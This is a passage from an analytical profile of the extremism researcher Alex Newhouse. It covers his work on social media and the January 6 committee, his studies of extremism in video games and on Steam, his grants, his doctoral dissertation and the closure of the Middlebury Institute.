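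Newhouse thought the platforms could have made the day much less dangerous by interrupting this process at any stage. One company, the chat service Discord, did intervene, closing a pro-Trump forum within hours of the tweet because its users were discussing travel to Washington and the city's gun laws. Brian Fishman, who had led Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, testified that Facebook should have acted more aggressively against "Stop the Steal", the campaign to overturn the election, but he did not believe this would have prevented the violence. Newhouse and Conroy's analysis could show how the message had spread, but not how many people would have stayed at home if a platform had removed it.

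Newhouse told Hendrix that the companies had been slow because moderators had traditionally reviewed posts one at a time, out of context, looking mainly for racial slurs and Islamic State flags. This missed movements whose members broke few rules individually but encouraged violence together. His explanation recalls his argument about Atomwaffen. Facebook had begun publicising the removal of whole networks only in 2020, starting with the Boogaloo movement. Newhouse wanted companies to share much more information about threats to democracy, as they already did about terrorist videos and manifestos.

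Newhouse's curriculum vitae is the only source for some of his other contributions. It says that he advised investigators and members of Congress on groups such as the Oath Keepers and Proud Boys, drafted parts of the public hearings of June and July 2022, and supplied written material that the committee used in its final report. It doesn't identify which passages of the report used his material.

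### The Just Security article

The committee published its report in December 2022 without a separate chapter or appendix on social media. The next month, Newhouse, Conroy and Dean Jackson, another member of the purple team, responded in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*. They accepted that Trump had been instrumental in the attack, but thought the focus on him had left out the right-wing networks that spread his claims and the social media companies that let them. They wrote that the absence of a chapter did not mean the investigation had cleared the companies.

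They argued that a company has a duty to guard against abuse of its service, whether or not a particular post leads to violence. Their case for the platforms' responsibility therefore does not depend on proof that social media caused the attack, which avoids the difficulty that Fishman raised. The charge is also narrower, since a company can neglect its duty without having changed the outcome.

The three investigators had expected to find that large platforms tolerated violent and misleading posts to protect their profits, but they found little direct evidence of this in the 2020 election. Employees who wanted stronger action had more often met resistance for political reasons. At Twitter, staff drafted a rule against coded calls for violence after Trump told the Proud Boys to "stand back and stand by" in a debate. Del Harvey, the executive in charge of safety, blocked it because a phrase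 such as "locked and loaded" could refer to self-defence. The phrase appeared in only a small fraction of the hundreds of tweets the staff had collected, so they concluded that Harvey really wanted to avoid a confrontation with right-wing users.

Nearly all the fastest-growing Facebook groups between the election and 6 January were connected to Stop the Steal. They grew mainly because a few organisers sent huge numbers of invitations, and Facebook's recommendation algorithm was not responsible. Jackson told Hendrix that 0.3% of the groups' members had sent 30% of the invitations. Fishman said that Facebook could have used an existing policy against coordinated harm but did not. He also said that a general ban on denying the election result would have been indefensible, because so much of the conservative media was denying it too.

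The evidence of political caution is substantial, but it comes largely from employees whose companies had overruled them. Harvey never testified. Committee staff drafted a subpoena, but Liz Cheney, the committee's vice chair, did not sign it, according to *What the Jan. 6 probe found out about social media* (2023), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Political and financial motives are also hard to separate, since a company that angers half the country may lose users or face hostile laws.

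Newhouse and the other two investigators asked Congress to give researchers access to platform data and to lead a public discussion of content moderation. They thought legislators paid too much attention to algorithms, because people who wanted extremist material could find it by searching. This was a change of emphasis for Newhouse, who had told Seven Days that he hoped European-style laws would help close "algorithmic, systemic radicalization pipelines".

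### What the committee left out, and the replies

The purple team wrote a 122-page draft on about 15 social media networks. In it, the team accused the platforms of responding late to far-right extremism and bending their rules for fear of conservative anger. Committee leaders cut the draft to a handful of pages and then dropped it as a separate part of the report, though some of its evidence informed the hearings. The committee's only recommendation on regulation in the final report was that congressional committees keep evaluating the policies of media companies that had radicalized their users. The Washington Post reported on the draft on 17 January 2023 and published the full text that afternoon.

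People familiar with the matter told the Post that the committee's leaders had been reluctant to examine extremism in the Republican Party beyond Trump and had worried about a public fight with powerful companies. They said Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, had resisted a greater focus on social media. Lofgren denied this. She said she had edited the report so that it cited the committee's own evidence, and that the social media findings had gone into other parts of it. Bennie Thompson, the chairman, did not reply to the newspaper.

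In O'Sullivan, Ash and Cohen's *Jan. 6 Committee failed to hold social media companies to account*, a committee lawyer defended the report's focus on Trump. Another source said more sharply that some staff had wanted their own work to be the centre of the investigation. Newhouse was less critical than the headlines, telling Hendrix that the members had made appropriate decisions and had told "one piece of the story". Jacob Glick, a lawyer on the purple team, stressed that nine members with very different politics had needed to agree on a single account. He also told O'Sullivan and colleagues that nobody had fact-checked the leaked draft and that it contained some errors.

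The companies' responses concerned the draft, not the Just Security article. YouTube said it had closed thousands of channels before 6 January and removed thousands of videos, most of them before they reached 100 views. Reddit said it had found no evidence of coordinated calls for violence on its site. Meta declined to comment to the Post and referred CNN to an earlier statement that it was cooperating with the committee. Twitter, which had dismissed most of its communications staff, did not respond.

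## Research on video games, doctoral study and current position, 2022–2026

While he was still deputy director of CTEC, Newhouse told Bloomberg's podcast The Big Take that social interactions in games "drive an increased vulnerability to extremism and radicalization". He presented this as a finding and said his team was studying the relationships players build during a game. CTEC quoted his remarks on its website.

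He did most of this research with Rachel Kowert, then research director of Take This, a nonprofit concerned with mental health in gaming. Kowert told Vice (*DHS to Spend Almost $700,000 Investigating Radicalization in Gaming*) that she contacted Newhouse after finding no research on extremism in games. In 2021 the two joined a roundtable at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), where, she said, people were mostly speculating because of the lack of research.

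One possible explanation for the claim is identity fusion, in which a person's sense of self merges with a group. Earlier research suggests this can happen quickly in multiplayer games, and a player who feels fused with a team may also take on its members' beliefs. To test the idea, researchers would need to record players' friendships and beliefs over time and compare them with those of similar people who play alone or not at all. Newhouse's three main studies of games have simpler designs.

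### Hate speech on three Minecraft servers

One edition of Minecraft, a block-building game, lets players run their own servers, largely without supervision from the game's owner, Microsoft. In *Breaking the Building Blocks of Hate*, Kowert, Botelho and Newhouse analysed almost 1.5 million chat messages that about 9,000 people sent on three such servers from January to March 2022. GamerSafer, a moderation software company, supplied the anonymised messages and disciplinary records. The ADL published the study in July 2022.

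The researchers searched for terms on lists compiled by the ADL and Middlebury, and also ran the messages through Perspective, a program that rates how toxic a text is. They classed 0.5% of messages as hateful and 2% as severely toxic. Hateful messages were 21% more common in public chats than in private ones, perhaps because players wanted to provoke a reaction. The extreme term that players most often used as an insult was one that right-wing networks had popularised in the mid-2010s. Kowert and colleagues took this as a sign that extremist language had become normal, but noted that many people who use the word don't know its racist and sexist connotations.

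The study also found that players sent 93% less hate after a temporary ban, but the ban may not have caused all of that drop. The researchers could match only 48 disciplinary incidents of all kinds to the chat, and they had no comparison group of similar offenders who went unpunished. Moderators tend to step in when a player is behaving unusually badly, so some improvement was likely even without a ban. Kowert and colleagues also don't say whether they allowed for the time a banned player spent locked out. They found no link between the frequency of moderation and the amount of hate on a server over time.

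The server with the most detailed rules and the most moderators per player had the least hate. It was also the smallest, with older players and mostly cooperative play, any of which could explain the difference. One server, used mainly by 14- to 18-year-olds, supplied 94% of the data, and the researchers warned that their results did not represent Minecraft as a whole.

### The survey of players

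*Taking it to the extreme* (Kowert, Kilmer and Newhouse, 2024) is based on an online survey that 423 people completed in early 2023. The researchers removed 56 who lived outside the United States and Britain and six whose answers looked unreliable, leaving 361. Newhouse helped to conceive the study, obtain the funding and edit the paper, while Kowert and Kilmer handled the data.

About 86% of these players reported some contact with extremist content in games. The rates varied greatly by type:

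| Type of content | Witnessed it | Were a direct target |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 77% | 47% |
| Racism | 77% | 24% |
| Hostility to LGBT people | 76% | 49% |
| White nationalism | 62% | 31% |
| Anti-government extremism | 29% | 14% |
| Islamism | 25% | 7% |

Kowert and colleagues define extremism as the belief that a group can succeed only through hostile action against outsiders, but their headline figure depends on questionnaire definitions of racism and misogyny that include ordinary prejudice. A player who had once heard a sexist insult could count as having encountered extremism. The figure for white nationalism is more relevant to extremism, but it is far higher than the 23% of players in a 2019 ADL survey who had come across discussion of white supremacist ideology.

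Part of that gap may come from the sample, which was made up of people willing to discuss bad behaviour in games. Kowert and colleagues acknowledged that such people may have experienced more of it than most players. About a fifth of respondents were non-binary, gender non-conforming or questioning, a much larger share than in the general population. *Extremism in games*, a journal editorial from January 2026, nevertheless describes the survey as "large-scale".

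Even a representative survey of this kind could not show that games cause radicalization. Respondents reported what they remembered seeing, at a single point in time, so the researchers did not know whether respondents' beliefs had changed afterwards. Kowert and colleagues write that they asked about taking part in extremist behaviour as well as witnessing it, but they give no figures for the answers. They state that their findings do not suggest that gaming causes radicalization, which is much more cautious than what Newhouse had told Bloomberg. They were concerned that players who constantly hear such language may come to accept it, and that recruiters could take advantage of this.

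### Extremist groups on Steam

Steam is the dominant online shop for PC games and also a social network where users can add friends, decorate a profile and form groups. In *Extremist identity creation through performative infighting on Steam*, Newhouse and Kowert (2025) came closest to studying the relationships in Newhouse's claim. They started with the 173 members of one group that promoted eco-fascism, a blend of fascism and environmentalism, then listed every other group those members belonged to and everyone in those groups. This method, called snowball sampling, produced a network of 11,591 groups and almost 3.4 million users.

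Those totals measure the search's reach, not the size of a movement. Four of the 173 members each belonged to more than 2,000 groups, while the median member belonged to 52. Newhouse and Kowert recognised that many of the outlying groups were probably ordinary gaming groups. The ten groups that shared the most members with the first one, between 28 and 60 each, are better evidence. All ten openly displayed white supremacist, neo-Nazi or other far-right symbols or terms. The first group was therefore part of a tight extremist cluster, but a search that starts from one hand-picked group can't show how common such clusters are on Steam.

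The paper's main new idea is "performative infighting", in which members of a movement act out hostility towards each other without much real disagreement. Newhouse and Kowert argue that these staged quarrels can strengthen a movement by giving the participants a shared identity. Researchers have usually thought that infighting damages a movement, and activists have tried to provoke it among the far right. If Newhouse and Kowert are right, two neo-Nazi groups that trade insults are not necessarily about to split.

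Membership lists show that extremists gather on Steam, but not whether they became extremists there. Newhouse and Kowert's description of an earlier ADL review of the platform implies that much of the content was too extreme to be aimed at newcomers. If so, Steam mostly helps committed extremists find each other. They could still become more dangerous together, but this is different from games making ordinary players vulnerable to extremism.

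Greipl and colleagues looked for a more direct connection by comparing people's reasons for playing games with signs of radical attitudes and belief in conspiracy theories. According to *The dark and the light side of gaming, volume II*, a journal editorial from April 2026, they found no strong evidence that gaming straightforwardly drives extremism, and concluded that it can help or hinder radicalization depending on the player's circumstances. In *Tracking down the Candy Crush Terrorist*, they also observe that researchers often discuss the potential for recruitment through games but know little about how much of it happens. Newhouse's claim is still plausible, but neither his studies nor this one establishes it.

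### Grants and company partnerships

Newhouse's CV lists him as principal investigator on DHS grants of $630,000 and $700,000 and a $50,000 grant from Middlebury. The grants total $1.38 million, the figure he cites on his website. One page there describes the whole sum as federal funding, but the federal part was $1.33 million.

CTEC used the first grant to develop a game with the iThrive Games Foundation to teach teenagers to recognise and resist extremist recruiters. When Middlebury announced the project, Newhouse said adolescents were especially vulnerable to recruitment but also especially able to learn to resist it. In the finished version, the player exchanges messages with J, a lonely friend who has moved away and joined the fans of a fictional anime series. J comes to believe that the fans must fight corruption in the real world, and seems to be planning an attack. Another character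 advises the player to tell J that they are there for her.

DHS paid for an independent evaluation, RTI International's *Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism* (2024). CTEC had planned to test the game on at least 250 teenagers, but only 13 played it, and nine completed surveys both before and after playing. The developers had lost time by changing the game from multiplayer to single-player, and many schools did not reply. Some schools were wary of the subject or of working with DHS.

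The evaluators could not draw conclusions about the game's effect from nine teenagers. They became more familiar with the term "extremism", but no more confident about what to do if a classmate was radicalizing. None said they would feel comfortable talking directly to the classmate, which was the game's main advice, and most would tell a parent. RTI International noted that the game never suggested telling a trusted adult or the police, even when an attack seemed imminent. The teenagers' preference for telling a parent was arguably more sensible than the game's advice.

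The second DHS grant funded a joint project of CTEC, Take This and Logically to train game developers and community managers to detect and prevent extremist activity. It also funded the survey of players. The grant was originally $699,763 but later fell to $686,633, according to the entry *EMW-2022-GR-00036* in HigherGov's database of government awards.

Newhouse also supervised students on partnerships with two companies. They worked with Roblox, an online platform where users make and play games, on detecting and countering networks of violent and hateful users, and with Spectrum Labs on developing datasets of toxic, white supremacist and violent behaviour in seven languages. Newhouse does not say how either company used the work.

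### Emerging technology and the move to Boulder

In 2023 Newhouse began a doctorate in political science at the University of Colorado Boulder. He stayed at CTEC as senior research fellow for emerging technology from June 2023 to August 2024, according to his curriculum vitae. In a profile of him, the Middlebury Institute dates the fellowship from 2022 but also says he held it while pursuing his doctorate. His posts at Boulder all begin in 2023 or later, so the 2023 date is probably right.

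As a fellow, he supervised CTEC's projects on games and led research on how technologies such as AI were affecting extremism and terrorism. The results of the AI research are hard to judge because his curriculum vitae lists no publication on AI and extremism after the 2020 study of GPT-3, even though millions of people were starting to use ChatGPT and rival language models in this period. Newhouse includes AI safety and misuse among the topics he comments on, but his website lists no interview or statement about generative AI from 2023 or later.

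His work at Boulder has extended beyond extremism. He has helped study how partisan American news outlets illustrated their coverage of COVID-19, how financial markets react to political messages, and what Australians thought about the referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. He received a master's degree in political science in May 2025.

### The dissertation

In *Measuring Online-Offline Relationships in Political Violence*, Newhouse asks when online extremist communities produce violence offline and how researchers can measure the connection on a large scale. He wants to distinguish cases where online activity predicts violence from cases where it does not, a comparison missing from his article on the warnings before the Capitol attack. In his view, whether violence follows depends on how a community is organised, how coherent its ideology is, and what the platform allows its users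 to do, and he rejects the idea of a simple, direct path from posting to violence.

He planned three empirical chapters. The first would map extremist networks from 2018 to 2024 and test whether certain patterns of links tend to precede violent events. These patterns include density, the share of possible links between members that exist, and centralization, the extent to which links run through a few people. He had not measured either in his 2021 article on accelerationism.

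For the second chapter, he would use machine learning to track the language of accelerationist communities over time. He would test whether communities whose members converge on one ideology are more likely to turn to collective violence.

The third would compare platforms with different rules on matters such as anonymity and moderation. Newhouse plans to use changes in platform policy as natural experiments. If one platform tightens its rules and a similar one does not, a researcher can measure how much each changes over the same period and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. The result is the effect of the new rules if the two platforms would otherwise have followed the same trend. But banned users may move to the second platform, as the Proud Boys' audience moved to Telegram, and change it too.

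The rarity of attacks is a problem for all three chapters, because even a huge collection of posts offers few cases from which to learn what precedes an attack.

In September 2025 Newhouse presented a related paper, "'The Happening Is Coming': Apocalyptic Rhetoric on 4chan Following Mass Casualty Attacks", at the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association. Because the date of an attack is known, a researcher can compare posts from before and after it. But this comparison would show how violence affects what people write, which is the reverse of the dissertation's main question. By April 2026 he was drafting a second chapter on this subject, so he may have changed his plan.

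Newhouse probably now expects to complete his doctorate in May 2028, the date given in a newer version of his curriculum vitae that includes a grant from spring 2026. An older version gives May 2027, the same month his dissertation page lists for his defence.

### Current position

Newhouse is a doctoral candidate at Boulder, according to the *About* page of his website, which he last updated in April 2026. He has also been a non-resident senior fellow at the Middlebury Institute's CTEC since March 2025. A profile of him by RUSI, a British security research institute, connects him with a project on gender and radicalization in gaming communities.

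Since October 2025 he has been a research fellow at the National Humanities Alliance in Washington. He leads a study of the careers of Americans in the humanities, using anonymised data from LinkedIn. To analyse what people write in their profiles, he combines older methods of text analysis with several language models that run on local machines.

The same month, he received a $3,000 Humane Studies Fellowship from the Institute for Humane Studies to study polarization and political behaviour in language models. In 2019 and 2020 he had studied what extremists could make a model write, whereas this project examines the political behaviour of models themselves. Newhouse has not described the new project's design or results on his website.

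### The closure of the Middlebury Institute

Middlebury's trustees voted in August 2025 to end all in-person programmes at the Middlebury Institute by summer 2027. In April 2026 Middlebury decided to close the remaining online degrees too, according to the institute's *Middlebury Concluding Programs at the Institute by Summer 2027*. The institute had run deficits for years, and enrolment had fallen from about 750 in 2011 to under 500. The Middlebury Campus reported in *What will it mean to close the Institute?* (2025) that about 130 full-time employees would lose their jobs. The dean, Jeff Dayton-Johnson, thought the trustees had also considered the Trump administration's pressure on universities, since the institute needed federal money and international students.

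On 19 August 2026 Soka University of America (2026), a small university in southern California, announced that it would take over the Monterey campus and continue some of the graduate programmes there from autumn 2027. These include the master's degree in nonproliferation and terrorism studies, which Newhouse took. Middlebury expected the sale to close in September. Monterey County Now reported that the universities did not disclose the price.

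In May 2026 Middlebury said it would keep its affiliation with CTEC through summer 2027. Middlebury has not announced what will happen after that, though it has promised to keep the institute's older James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. CTEC was still publishing student research in 2026 under Blazakis, now its executive director.
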